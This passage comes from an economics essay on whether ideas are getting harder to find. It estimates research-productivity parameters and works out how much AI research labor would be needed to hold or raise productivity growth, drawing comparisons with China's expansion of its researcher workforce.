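| Erdil and colleagues, maximum likelihood | 1.3 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Ekerdt and Wu, before adjusting for ability | 1 (assumed) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
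| Ekerdt and Wu, after adjusting for ability | 1 (assumed) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last two rows start from a lower figure partly because they are based on counts of people since 1960, while Bloom and colleagues use spending since the 1930s. The proportional change may therefore be more informative than the level. If the same proportional change applied to the estimate of 3.1, β would be about 1.7.

Duplicated work and falling average ability both reduce output per researcher as the research workforce grows. Duplication, represented by a λ below 1, does so for as long as the number of researchers grows, even if all of them are equally able. Average ability falls as the share of the workforce in research rises, and stops falling when that share levels off. Both effects are present in historical data, so an estimate of λ that ignores ability is likely to be too low.

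This matters for AI because all copies of a trained model have the same ability. Running more copies would not lower average ability, so λ might be closer to 1 for AI researchers than historical data on people suggest. That is an inference from the economic model, and Ekerdt and Wu do not test it. Identical copies might also pursue the same ideas and make the same mistakes more often than people do, which would lower λ.

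### Does measuring percentage growth exaggerate the decline?

Part of the fall in research productivity comes from measuring progress in percentages, as in the earlier example of crop yields. With λ = 1, the absolute gain per researcher stays constant when β = 1 and shrinks only when β is higher.

For the whole US economy, β is 3.1, so each doubling of TFP lowers research productivity by 88 percent. Research productivity would fall by 50 percent even if each researcher kept adding the same absolute amount to TFP, because that amount is half as large relative to a doubled TFP. But each researcher's absolute contribution also falls, by 77 percent. Absolute contributions fall for corn, soybeans and wheat too, where β is higher still.

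The objection is stronger for individual firms. Their β is 1.1 when measured by sales, so a research staff of fixed size adds nearly the same number of dollars in sales each year, and almost all of the measured decline comes from dividing that gain by a growing total. For chips, β is 0.2, so a researcher's absolute contribution rises by about 74 percent with each doubling of density, even though research productivity falls.

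For some technologies, as for life expectancy, it is not obvious which quantity to measure in percentages. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a measure of A that should eventually grow exponentially when research effort does. The choice can matter a lot, as in their chess example, where they treat a gain of 143 points on the Elo scale, which rates players and programs, as multiplying a program's efficiency by about 2.7.

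Suppose a program is rated at 3,000 points and a team of fixed size improves it by 50 points a year. The rating rises by 1.7 percent in the first year but by only 1.4 percent ten years later, so research productivity seems to fall when measured by the rating's percentage growth. It seems constant when measured by the program's efficiency, which grows by 42 percent every year.

The choice of measure does not invalidate calculations of how many researchers it would take to reach a target, as long as β and the target use the same measure. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, holding percentage growth constant until TFP doubles would take 8.6 times as many researchers. Holding absolute gains constant is less demanding but would still take 4.3 times as many, so research effort would have to keep growing.

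### Are ideas or growth harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues compare research effort directly with growth, so their estimates cannot show whether research now produces fewer ideas or ideas now produce less growth. The patent study mentioned earlier, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), examines the two steps separately. In it, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues combine US patent records with Census Bureau data on nearly all private employers outside agriculture from 1977 to 2021. Their data show the familiar pattern, in which R&D spending tripled after inflation while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

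Fort and colleagues find that patents per dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. To allow for differences in quality, they also count how often other firms cite the patents and how many patents are "breakthroughs", meaning that their wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Both measures also rose relative to R&D spending.

The firm-level estimates of β given earlier come from publicly traded companies, where patents per dollar fell but the two quality measures rose. The share of patents that Fort and colleagues could match to such companies fell from 63 to 55 percent. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 percent, so studies of manufacturing also miss much of recent invention.

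The study then compares each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, when a firm spent 10 percent more on R&D, it received about 2.6 percent more patents, and by the mid-2010s this had risen to about 4.8 percent. The spending may not have caused the patents, but there is no sign in these figures that an extra dollar has become less effective. After accounting for research inputs, Fort and colleagues found a clear decline in patenting across all firms in only 2 of 18 versions of the analysis.

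In the second step, from ideas to growth, firms whose stock of patents grew faster also tended to have faster growth in sales per worker, and this link was strongest in the most recent years. After 2002, growth was unusually low in the part explained by influences common to all firms rather than by their own patents. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk essay on the productivity slowdown, similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

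Bloom and colleagues could reply that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth. Fort and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the steady link between patents and growth makes it less of a concern.

A stronger reply is that patents per dollar measure absolute output, whereas research productivity is based on percentage growth. In the idea production function with λ = 1, the number of new ideas per researcher is α × A^(1−β), which rises with A whenever β is below 1. Patents per dollar can therefore rise while research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, falls, for any β between 0 and 1. A rise in patents per dollar conflicts with a β of 3.1 only if each patent adds about as much to technology as earlier ones did.

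The same reply applies to the link between patents and growth. Fort and colleagues relate a firm's growth to the percentage growth of its patent stock. As the stock grows, the same percentage growth requires more new patents every year. A firm could therefore benefit as much as ever from each 1 percent increase in its patents and still need more and more research to produce that increase.

Fort and colleagues adjust R&D spending for consumer prices, which have risen more slowly than skilled workers' wages. Adjusting for wages instead, as Bloom and colleagues do, would make research effort grow more slowly and patents per unit of effort rise even faster, so the choice of price index does not explain why the two papers disagree. The patent evidence is a good reason to doubt that discovery has become as difficult as a β of 3.1 implies, but it does not show that β is 0.

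If Fort and colleagues are right, AI researchers could still produce more inventions, which could still help the firms that own them. But part of the slowdown would have causes that adding researchers, human or AI, would not fix. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas, and they mention regulation and market structure as other possible influences on growth.

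## How many extra researchers would each field need?

If growth has lagged behind research effort mainly because ideas have become harder to find, we can use an estimate of β to calculate how many researchers a given rate of progress would require. The number depends heavily on whether the goal is to maintain today's rate, return to an earlier one, or double today's. For each goal, the required research factor is the number of effective researchers needed by a given date divided by today's number. AI would have to make up any shortfall in human researchers.

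### Deriving the required research factor

Suppose technology is to improve m times as fast, starting now. The level of technology is the same just before and just after the change, so A^(−β) is the same too, and only S^λ can make the difference. It has to rise m-fold, which gives

immediate jump in researchers = m^(1/λ)

Technology then grows at the new rate, g, and ideas get harder to find as it advances. The steady-path formula gives the research growth that keeps the rate at g:

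yearly growth of researchers = β × g / λ

Putting the two together, after T years

required research factor = m^(1/λ) × e^(β × g × T / λ)

where e is about 2.72 and growth compounds continuously. The first term depends on how much faster technology has to improve, and the second on how far it has improved since the start. If a technology doubles while its growth rate stays the same, m is 1 and the factor is 2^(β/λ), whether the doubling takes two years or fifty.

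### The whole economy

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. With these values, research labor would have to grow by 4 percent a year to keep TFP growing at 1.25 percent a year. Jones assumes that the US labor force grows by 1 percent a year, and the number of human researchers would grow at the same rate if their share of the workforce stayed constant. After 20 years, the economy would need 2.2 times as many researchers as today but would have only 1.2 times as many human researchers. AI would have to supply the difference, which is about equal to today's research workforce. After 40 years, the gap would be about 3.5 times today's research workforce.

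AI research effort would match that of human researchers after about 23 years on this path. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, so AI would by then be doing the work of up to about 12 million people. The world total is the better base for this conversion because, as Jones points out, countries like Luxembourg and Singapore don't grow only through their own researchers' ideas.

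The other two targets need far more researchers. In Bloom and colleagues' data, TFP grew about 1.8 times as fast in the 1930s as in the latest period. Restoring that rate requires immediately increasing the number of researchers to 1.8 times today's level if λ is 1, or 2.2 times if λ is 0.75. Doubling today's rate requires an immediate increase to 2.5 times today's level if λ is 0.75, then 8 percent more researchers every year.

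The table compares the three targets, again with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. The AI columns show multiples of today's research workforce, assuming the number of human researchers grows by 1 percent a year.

| Target | TFP growth | Immediate jump | Research growth afterwards | AI needed at once | AI needed after 20 years | AI needed after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold today's rate | 1.25% | none | 4% a year | 0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
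| Restore the 1930s rate | 2.25% | 2.2-fold | 7.2% a year | 1.2 | 8.0 | 38 |
| Double today's rate | 2.5% | 2.5-fold | 8% a year | 1.5 | 11 | 60 |

For the two faster targets, most of the extra research effort is needed after the jump. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so effort also has to grow faster for as long as the target lasts. The same formula applies to a tenfold acceleration, which appears in some simulations of AI research.

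These figures depend heavily on the estimate of β/λ, which is 3.2 here. Erdil and colleagues' maximum likelihood estimate of 4.1 is the highest in the previous section. At that value, holding today's rate would take AI labor equal to 1.6 times today's workforce after 20 years and 6.3 times after 40. Ekerdt and Wu's adjustment for falling ability lowers β/λ to about 1.7, which reduces the AI labor needed to 0.3 and 0.8 times today's workforce.

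In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) tried a cruder correction for the same problem. They assumed that the wage of a researcher of fixed ability rose 1 percentage point a year faster than graduate pay. This lowers β for the economy to 2.5, so AI would have to supply about 0.6 times today's workforce after 20 years and 2.0 times after 40. The β for chips stays at 0.2.

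Growth in the human workforce matters less. If the number of human researchers stayed constant, AI would have to supply labor equal to 1.2 times today's workforce after 20 years, instead of 1.0 times. If the number kept growing by 2.1 percent a year, the US rate from 2003 to 2018, AI would have to supply 0.7 times today's workforce.

The answer also depends on which growth rate counts as today's. In slides from 2018, Bloom and colleagues put TFP growth in US private business at 1.2 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and 0.7 percent from 2003 to 2015. Keeping growth at 0.7 percent would require research labor to grow about 2.2 percent a year, and after 20 years AI would need to supply labor equal to a third of today's research workforce. Returning to 1.2 percent, which is 1.7 times as fast, would require about twice as many researchers immediately, then growth of 3.8 percent a year. After 20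 years, AI would have to supply labor equal to about 3.2 times today's workforce.

### Sudden and gradual increases

Steady growth depends only on the ratio β/λ, so λ has little effect on how fast research must grow to sustain it. Bloom and colleagues note in the slides that a statement such as "research must double every 13 years to maintain growth" is true for every value of λ.

An immediate jump depends only on λ, and the historical record provides little evidence about its value. *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (Davidson 2022), which estimates what research spending is worth to society, uses 0.75 but treats anything from 0.4 to 1 as possible. The table shows how much the results vary across that range.

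| λ | Jump to restore the 1930s rate | Jump to double today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.75 | 2.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 0.4 | 4.3-fold | 5.7-fold |

To double the rate immediately, AI would have to contribute as much as today's whole research workforce if λ is 1, and 4.7 times as much if λ is 0.4. In both cases, research would then have to grow about 8 percent a year.

The right λ may also depend on how quickly the number of researchers grows. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication and the shortage of talent to matter more when a country tries to double its research within a year than when it expands gradually. Copies of an AI model would avoid the shortage of talent but would still duplicate work, so a λ near 1 seems optimistic for a sudden increase.

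Even with enough researchers, progress might not speed up at once. Alston and Pardey criticize dividing each year's productivity growth by the number of researchers in the same year. In their account, research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over a long period and gradually goes out of date. A jump in agricultural research this year might therefore not raise yields for many years. Bloom and colleagues allow for a delay in one calculation, comparing TFP growth in semiconductor manufacturing with research done five years earlier.

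A country could also skip the jump and simply expand research faster. If effort grew by 8 percent a year instead of 4, TFP growth would climb from 1.25 percent toward 2.5 percent. Jones gives a formula for the time it takes to get halfway:

years to halfway = ln((starting rate + steady rate) / starting rate) / (β × steady rate)

With β = 2.4, the answer is about 18 years. After 20 years, this gradual path would use five times today's researchers, compared with more than twelve times on the path that begins with a jump. However, most of the gradual path's faster progress would come decades later.

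### Comparing fields

With λ = 1, each time a technology's level doubles, maintaining its growth rate takes 2^β times as many researchers. This factor is 1.15 for chips, 8.6 for the whole economy, and between 23 and 147 for corn, depending on which research is included. By this measure, chips need the smallest increase of any field with a positive β, and corn needs the largest.

However, the time a doubling takes varies widely between fields. Chip density doubles in two years, while corn yields take about 50 years at their average growth rate since 1969. Planning for the next decade therefore requires the research factor for ten years of growth, e^(10 × β × g), rather than for a doubling.

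The table gives both figures. For crops, the growth rate to maintain is the average from 1969 to 2009. The last column shows the jump in researchers that would return each field to its growth rate at the start of its data. The data start in the 1930s for the economy, 1969 for crops and 1971 for chips.

| Field | β | Rate to hold | Research factor per doubling of technology | Research factor per decade | Jump to restore the starting rate |
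|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 35% | 1.15 | 2.0 | none |
| Cotton, seed research only | 2.5 | 1.4% | 5.7 | 1.4 | none |
| Whole US economy | 3.1 | 1.3% | 8.6 | 1.5 | 1.8-fold |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 3.7 | 0.9% | 13 | 1.4 | 1.9-fold |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 3.8 | 1.2% | 14 | 1.6 | none |
| Corn, with crop protection | 4.5 | 1.4% | 23 | 1.9 | 2.3-fold |
| Corn, seed research only | 7.2 | 1.4% | 147 | 2.7 | 2.3-fold |

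Over a decade, chips need a larger proportional increase in research effort than any other field in the table except corn seeds. Moore's law requires five doublings in ten years, and each takes about 15 percent more research effort, so effort has to double over the decade. Wheat's β is eighteen times that of chips, but its yields grow so slowly that research effort only has to rise by about 40 percent. If the human workforce in each field grew by 1 percent a year, then after ten years AI would have to supply labor equal to 0.9 times today's research workforce in chips, 1.6 times in corn seeds and 0.4 times in the economy as a whole.

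Software is a more extreme case. Its β is about 0.8 if λ is 1, so each time efficiency doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes only 1.7 times as many researchers. But by one estimate, the efficiency of training AI models triples every year. Keeping up that rate would take 2.4 times as many researchers each year, or about 6,600 times as many after a decade. Hiring alone cannot increase the number of researchers that much, so either efficiency gains will slow or AI will have to do nearly all the research.

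The ranking changes again if the goal is to return to an earlier growth rate. The jump in researchers this requires depends only on λ and on how far growth has slowed, not on β. Chips need no jump because density has grown at a steady rate since 1971, and soybeans and cotton need none because their yields were growing faster in 2009 than in 1969. Corn does need one, because its yield growth has slowed by more than half. Research on corn, including crop protection, grew by 4.2 percent a year, well below the 6.2 percent needed to hold yield growth at its average rate.

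This lets us calculate a jump for medicine, which has no β. According to Bloom and colleagues, progress against cancer peaked around 1990 at more than 100 years of life saved per 1,000 people, then fell to about 60 in the 2000s. Regaining the peak would take about 1.7 times as many researchers with λ = 1, or twice as many with λ = 0.75. Without a β, we can't calculate how fast research would then have to grow to stay at that level.

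If λ is the same in every field, doubling the rate of progress takes the same initial increase in research everywhere, and the fields differ only in how much they need afterwards. After ten years, the required research factor is twice the square of the per-decade figure in the table, or about 4 for wheat, 4.5 for the economy, 8 for chips and 14 for corn seeds.

Each factor is a multiple of the field's own workforce, and workforces differ in size, so a field with a high factor may still need relatively few extra researchers. A 2.7-fold increase in corn seed research would take far fewer people, or AI systems, than a 1.5-fold increase across the economy.

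World agriculture has an official target for productivity growth. Virginia Tech's *Global farm productivity growth stalls, raising risks for food and markets* (2025) reports that agricultural TFP grew by only 0.76 percent a year over the past decade. Meeting demand sustainably by mid-century would take 2 percent a year, or 2.6 times as much. The number of researchers would have to rise 2.6-fold if λ = 1 and 3.6-fold if λ = 0.75.

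Bloom and colleagues compare US agricultural TFP with worldwide farm research and get a β of 2.7 or 2.8, depending on how they adjust spending for wages. To hold the 2 percent rate, research would then have to keep growing by about 5.5 percent a year, and after 25 years the world would need about ten times today's agricultural researchers with λ = 1. This figure is rough because the β describes American farms and the target covers the world. The lags that Alston and Pardey emphasize would also delay the benefit, which matters because the target has a deadline.

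### One-off and continuing additions

So far, AI research effort has grown every year. Suppose instead that AI systems equal to today's whole research workforce start work at once, and that their number then stays constant while human researchers continue to grow by 1 percent a year. To follow the growth rate over time, one can use the exact solution of the idea production function that Erdil and colleagues derive:

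A^β at the end = A^β at the start + β × α × (S^λ added up over the period)

The table applies this to the whole economy, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. In the last column, AI research effort starts at zero and grows just fast enough to hold the rate at 1.25 percent.

| | People only | One-off addition of AI | Continuing addition of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth at the start | 1.25% | 2.10% | 1.25% |
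| After 10 years | 1.03% | 1.44% | 1.25% |
| After 20 years | 0.88% | 1.11% | 1.25% |
| After 40 years | 0.70% | 0.78% | 1.25% |
| Total rise in TFP over 40 years | 44% | 62% | 65% |

The one-off addition immediately raises TFP growth by two-thirds, but after about 15 years growth is back at 1.25 percent and still falling. Growth falls because each further percentage gain takes more work, while the AI systems remain only as capable as they were at the start. After 40 years, growth is barely faster than it would have been without them.

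Even so, the one-off addition produces nearly as much total progress over the 40 years as the continuing one, although AI research effort ends up 3.5 times as large in the continuing case. This is because researchers who start today have decades to contribute. A large early addition is a good substitute for steady expansion if the goal is a high level of technology in 2066, but a poor one if the goal is growth that lasts beyond then.

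A one-off addition has a more lasting effect if total research effort then keeps growing at its old rate from the higher level. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, doubling it eventually puts technology about 17 years ahead of schedule, because effort would otherwise have taken that long to double. The lead is the same for any λ and β that fit the 4 percent path. The burst of faster growth is stronger and fades sooner with λ = 1 than with λ = 0.75.

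For chips, the same doubling would put density about ten years ahead of schedule. The extra growth would fall by half in about six years. Jones's figure for the same β is about 200 years because it is based on steady growth of 1 percent a year, and chip density grows 35 times as fast.

If the extra research stops, even the percentage lead eventually disappears. Davidson considers an extra $20 billion of research spending in a single year, on top of a world total of about $2 trillion. In a simplified calculation, this raises that year's productivity growth from 1 percent to 1.01 percent, and incomes stay 0.01 percent higher forever. If ideas get harder to find, the gain instead shrinks toward zero, because the extra researchers have made some discoveries that later researchers would have made anyway. With Davidson's β of 2.4, the percentage gain falls to about a fifth of its previous size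 each time TFP doubles. A company that lent its AI systems to science for a year and then withdrew them would bring some discoveries forward but leave long-run growth unchanged.

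## What happened when China and other countries added researchers?

Countries have already added many researchers, though more gradually than AI might. China's share of world research spending rose from 5 percent in 2000 to 30 percent in 2024, and most other large economies expanded their research too. If more researchers mean faster progress, the effect may be visible in the years since 2000.

### How many researchers there are

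Statisticians usually count full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one. By that measure, the world had about 10.7 million researchers in 2021, slightly more than Jones's figure of under 10 million. The estimate multiplies a population of about 7.9 billion by the UN's figure of 1,352 researchers per million people, reported in Medipol University's *Goal 9 • Industry, Innovation and Infrastructure*. In 2015 there were 1,143 per million, so the total number of researchers grew by about 3.9 percent a year. An earlier UNESCO count, summarized in CONAHEC's *Report Shows Global Disparities in Where Researchers Work*, rose by 21 percent between 2007 and 2013, or 3.2 percent a year.

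| Region | Researchers (full-time equivalents) | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| World | 10.7 million (2021) | 3.9% since 2015 |
| China | 3.0 million (2023) | about 7% since 2013 |
| European Union | 2.2 million (2024) | 3.9% since 2014 |
| United States | about 1.8 million (2022) | 3.7% since 2013 |

The figures for China and the EU come from Eurostat's *R&D personnel* (2026), which gives a growth rate for the United States but no total. The US total in the table is UNESCO's figure for 2013, extended at that growth rate. US growth of 3.7 percent a year is well above the 2.1 percent that Jones found for 2003 to 2018, so the slowdown he noticed may have ended.

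Comparing China's researcher numbers from 2000 and today would mix two definitions. Before 2009, most Chinese institutions reported "scientists and engineers", a UNESCO category, instead of researchers as the OECD defines them, according to the notes in CEIC's *China Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development*. The government also extended its survey to more firms in 2009.

Counts of total R&D personnel, which include technicians and support staff, cover a longer period. China had 922,000 in 2000, according to the National Science Board's *R&D personnel in selected regions or countries* (2018), and 7.95 million in 2025, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (2026). The number grew by 9.9 percent a year from 2000 to 2008 and by 8.1 percent a year from 2009 to 2025, so it rose rapidly both before and after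 the break. Over the first fifteen years, R&D personnel tripled in South Korea, grew by 43 percent in the EU, and fell in Japan and Russia.

The 7.95 million figure overstates China's lead. According to the OECD (2026), researchers make up only 42 percent of China's R&D personnel, compared with an average of 68 percent across the OECD and the EU. That share implies China had about 3.3 million researchers in 2025. The OECD also stopped publishing some Chinese R&D data in March 2023 because the spending and personnel figures were inconsistent. Chinese officials later confirmed errors in the business figures and revised them.

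### Research productivity in Chinese and German firms

Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity*, applied Bloom and colleagues' method for firms to examine whether extra researchers in China and Germany produced as much as earlier ones. The German data come from an annual survey of 64,902 firms between 1992 and 2017, half of which had 31 or fewer employees. The Chinese data cover 3,947 companies listed on the mainland stock exchanges between 2001 and 2019, which are much larger than the German firms.

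Like the US study, the study of German and Chinese firms compared successive decades and left out those in which a firm shrank. It also excluded the crisis years 2008 and 2009. Few firms appear in the data long enough for this comparison, so the estimates based on sales cover only 1,121 German and 516 Chinese firms. The averages give more weight to firms with more researchers.

| Measure of output | Germany: effective researchers | Germany: research productivity | China: effective researchers | China: research productivity |
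|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +3.8% | −7.8% | +21.4% | −27.3% |
| Employment | +2.8% | −7.0% | +24.0% | −15.4% |
| Sales per worker | +1.5% | −2.4% | +21.0% | −23.1% |
| Sales of new products | +4.9% | −3.7% | – | – |
| Stock market value | – | – | +21.2% | −29.3% |
| Average | +3.3% | −5.2% | +21.9% | −23.8% |

Research productivity halved about every 13 years in Germany, the same as in the US economy, and every three years in China.

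The Chinese figure mostly reflects how fast firms expanded their research staff. If a company's sales keep growing at 10 percent a year while its research staff grows by 22 percent a year, its research productivity falls about as fast as the staff grows. The share of listed companies doing any R&D rose from 40 percent in the first decade to 91 percent in the second, and many started from very little, much as Intel did in the 1970s. Research effort at the sampled companies grew more than twice as fast as R&D personnel in China as a whole. Research productivity fell by only 7.3 percent a year between the first and second halves of the 2010s, when most of the companies already had research departments, so that rate is a better guide to the effect of further expansion.

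In a later essay for the OECD, *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?*, Boeing and Hünermund warn that a firm can grow by using ideas from elsewhere, besides taking customers from rivals, and that the method credits those ideas to the firm's own research. This problem seems especially serious for China. A company that can license or copy foreign technology grows quickly with a small research staff, but has less left to copy as it catches up. Its measured research productivity would then fall even if new ideas at the frontier had not become harder to find.

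### What the extra researchers should have done to growth

For that reason, productivity at the technological frontier is the better test, and economists usually take the United States as the frontier. US private business TFP growth slowed from 1.2 percent a year before 2003 to 0.7 percent between 2003 and 2015, while China was expanding its research workforce. Whether this slowdown counts against the idea production function depends on how large an effect the function predicts from the added researchers.

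The predicted effect is surprisingly small. Spending shares in NCSES's *Discovery* (2026), a report by the US government's science statistics agency, show China rising from 4.8 to 29.6 percent of the world total between 2000 and 2024. If its share had stayed at 4.8 percent and other countries had spent what they did, world research spending in 2024 would have been about 26 percent lower. China's expansion therefore multiplied world research effort by 1.35 over 24 years, adding about 1.3 percentage points to its yearly growth. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, the steady-path formula turns this into

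extra growth of technology = 0.75 × 1.3 / 2.4 = 0.4 percentage points a year

This would be the eventual effect if China kept raising world research effort at the same pace indefinitely. Only about half of it would have occurred after 24 years. The table shows TFP growth in 2024, assuming that TFP growth was 1.2 percent in 2000 and that research effort outside China grew by 2.8 percent a year, Jones's figure for the OECD after 2003.

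| | China's share stays at 4.8% | China expands as it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find (β = 2.4) | 1.05% | 1.23% |
| Romer's case (β = 0) | 2.0% | 2.5% |

In Romer's case growth should have doubled, but it came nowhere near that. With β = 2.4, all of China's expansion only keeps growth at about its old rate when it would otherwise have slipped, and in 2024 the level of TFP is 2.6 percent higher than without the expansion. A semi-endogenous model predicts this lack of acceleration.

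The model doesn't fit the data closely, though. For 2009, the middle of the slow period, it gives growth of 1.2 percent with China's expansion and 1.1 percent without it, while actual growth over the period averaged 0.7 percent. The shortfall is several times larger than China's predicted contribution up to that point. We therefore can't determine from US productivity data whether Chinese researchers contributed as much to the frontier as the model assumes, or nothing at all. The data do rule out growth rising in proportion to research effort.

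### Catching up and the quality of Chinese research

The calculation treats a dollar of research spending in China as equal to a dollar spent anywhere else, which was probably wrong for the 2000s. Boeing and Hünermund interpret the falling productivity of Chinese firms as a move from imitating foreign inventions to original work. If they are right, much of the earlier research raised productivity in China without advancing the frontier. Even in 2024, only about 7 percent of China's R&D spending went to basic research, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024*. But a low share does not prove imitation, since American businesses spend only 6 percent of their R&D budgets on basic research.

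A related explanation is that researchers' average ability fell, as Ekerdt and Wu estimate it did in the United States. In China, about 7 percent of the people who took part in R&D in 2018 had doctorates (452,000 of 6.57 million), according to official figures in CSET's *Analysis of the State of Chinese R&D Personnel Development in 2018*.

However, Chinese papers became better on average as their number grew, which suggests that low quality is not the main explanation. The share of them that rank among the world's most cited 1 percent rose from 0.4 percent in 2006 to 1.3 percent in 2022, compared with 1.7 percent for American papers, according to NSF's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise*. The world average is about 1 percent, so China went from less than half the average to somewhat above it.

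Other recent measures also show China ahead of the United States. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, summarizes a January 2026 working paper by Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao, which finds that China produced over 35 percent of papers in top journals in 2022 and the United States about 25 percent. In 1980 the American share was 60 percent and China's was close to zero. Nippon.com's *Despite High Spending, Japan Trails Global Leaders in Top-Cited Science Papers* reports that Japan's science policy institute counted an average of 84,392 Chinese papers and 29,911 American papers a year among the most cited 10 percent in the natural sciences between 2022 and 2024.

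These numbers may make China's research look somewhat better than it is. Scientists in a large country can raise one another's citation counts, and NCSES warns that "paper mills", businesses that sell authorship of fraudulent articles, are distorting publication counts around the world. A more important limitation is that nearly four-fifths of China's R&D personnel work for businesses, where the goal is usually not to publish papers.

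Patent counts are a poor measure of research output for Chinese businesses. Chinese authorities have long subsidized patenting, which encourages firms to file applications for inventions of little value. Chinese applicants filed about 1.8 million patent applications in 2024, three times the American number, according to Down To Earth's *China surpasses US in research spending*. Filing in several countries costs more, so firms tend to do it only for inventions they expect to be worth something. Japan, with less than a quarter as many researchers as China, leads the world with 64,000 inventions filed in several countries, so most Chinese applications are evidently filed only in China.

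Catching up and low quality therefore explain the 2000s well but the 2020s less well, at least in science. There is less evidence about industrial research.

### Duplication, delays and single industries

Duplication would also reduce China's effect on the frontier. The calculation above uses λ = 0.75. With λ = 0.4, the bottom of Davidson's range, and the same ratio of β to λ, China's expansion adds about 0.12 percentage points to growth in 2024 instead of 0.18. There is little direct evidence on how often Chinese laboratories repeat work done elsewhere. Duplication may become more common if Chinese innovation policy is turning inward, as Boeing and Hünermund worry, because laboratories that exchange fewer results are more likely to spend time on the same discoveries.

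The timing of the expansion matters more. China accounted for 16 percent of world R&D spending in 2010, so over half of the rise in its share came later. About a third of its R&D posts in 2025 did not exist in 2020. If research takes a decade or more to raise productivity, as Alston and Pardey argue it does in agriculture, most of the effect of this recent research is still to come. A comparison with US productivity up to 2015 mainly tests the effect of research China did when its research sector was smaller and further behind.

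Some of the gains may already be visible in some industries. China now has more than half of the world's installed capacity of "new energy storage" (mostly batteries), and Science and Technology Daily also mentions its leadership in lidar, the laser sensors used in many self-driving cars. But installed capacity measures how much equipment a country has bought and built, and is weak evidence of how fast the technology is improving. A proper test would compare improvements in the cost or performance of batteries with the number of researchers working on them worldwide, as Bloom and colleagues did for chips.

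Rapid progress in one industry can also go undetected in national productivity figures. If an industry accounts for 1 percent of an economy and its productivity grows by 10 percent a year, it adds only about 0.1 percentage points to national TFP growth. China could have greatly accelerated progress in batteries without economists being able to detect it in US TFP.

The record fits diminishing returns much better than Romer's model, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much a Chinese researcher has added to the frontier. The early focus on catching up and the long delays are the two best-supported reasons to expect a small effect so far.

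### People who could still become researchers

Jones counts the enormous populations of China and India among the untapped sources of researchers, along with women and people from poorer families in rich countries.

China has about 4 researchers per 1,000 workers, compared with 11 in the average OECD country. If it reached the OECD average with its current workforce, it would have about 8 million researchers instead of 3 million. India is even further below the OECD average. Scientists, engineers and computing professionals make up less than 2 percent of its workers, compared with about 7 percent across the OECD and the EU. Even so, India's output of scientific papers nearly tripled between 2014 and 2024.

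Men make up two-thirds of researchers in the EU and about four-fifths in Japan. If women became researchers as often as men do now, the number of researchers would rise by nearly a third in the EU and by more than 60 percent in Japan.

Five million more Chinese researchers would increase the world total by almost half. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, TFP would eventually be about 13 percent higher than otherwise. But steady progress requires research effort to grow 4 percent a year, and the extra five million would cover only about ten years of that growth. India and the other groups could add some decades. Untapped talent could therefore postpone the need for AI researchers for a long time, but only if countries train and employ people much faster than they do now.

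### How AI researchers would differ

The most obvious difference between adding human researchers and adding AI researchers is training. A new scientist needs twenty years or more of education, and China's expansion depended on earlier reforms that produced more college graduates. Once a developer has trained an AI model, it can run as many equally able copies as its computers allow. AI research effort could therefore rise in a few years by more than China raised world effort in 24 years. Because China's expansion was gradual, we can learn little from it about λ, and therefore about the immediate effect of such a jump.

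Part of a larger research budget can also go to higher wages. In their essay for the OECD, Boeing and Hünermund cite earlier work by Austan Goolsbee, who found that when researchers are scarce, extra money tends to raise their salaries more than it raises the amount of research. China largely avoided this problem. Between 2020 and 2025 its R&D spending rose by 61 percent and its R&D personnel by 52 percent, so spending per person rose by only about 6 percent, before adjusting for inflation. AI systems aren't paid wages, but competition among developers for chips could raise the cost of running them.

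Location mattered a great deal for China because many of its firms started far from the frontier and had to learn what foreign competitors already knew. An AI model trained on the published literature can start closer to the frontier, and developers can offer it to laboratories in many countries at once. But much of what industrial researchers know is never published, and models would still have to learn it inside firms. If firms use AI mainly to adapt existing products, its effect on the frontier could be as hard to find as that of China's early research.

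Ideas are getting harder to find for AI and human researchers alike, and both risk duplicating work and face delays before a discovery raises productivity. Counts of papers and patents are also flawed measures of research progress for both, and could become less reliable because AI can write papers and patents cheaply.

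## How is computing power converted into a number of AI researchers?

Computer chips limit how many copies of a trained model can run, so estimates of the number of AI researchers start from inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models rather than train new ones. Economists and forecasters convert inference compute into AI research effort, the number of human researchers who would contribute as much as all running AI systems do.

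### From chips to researchers

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual conversion divides the tokens that chips can produce in a day by the tokens a model needs to do a day of human work:

AI research effort = (tokens per day × share used for research / tokens per human workday) × success rate × quality

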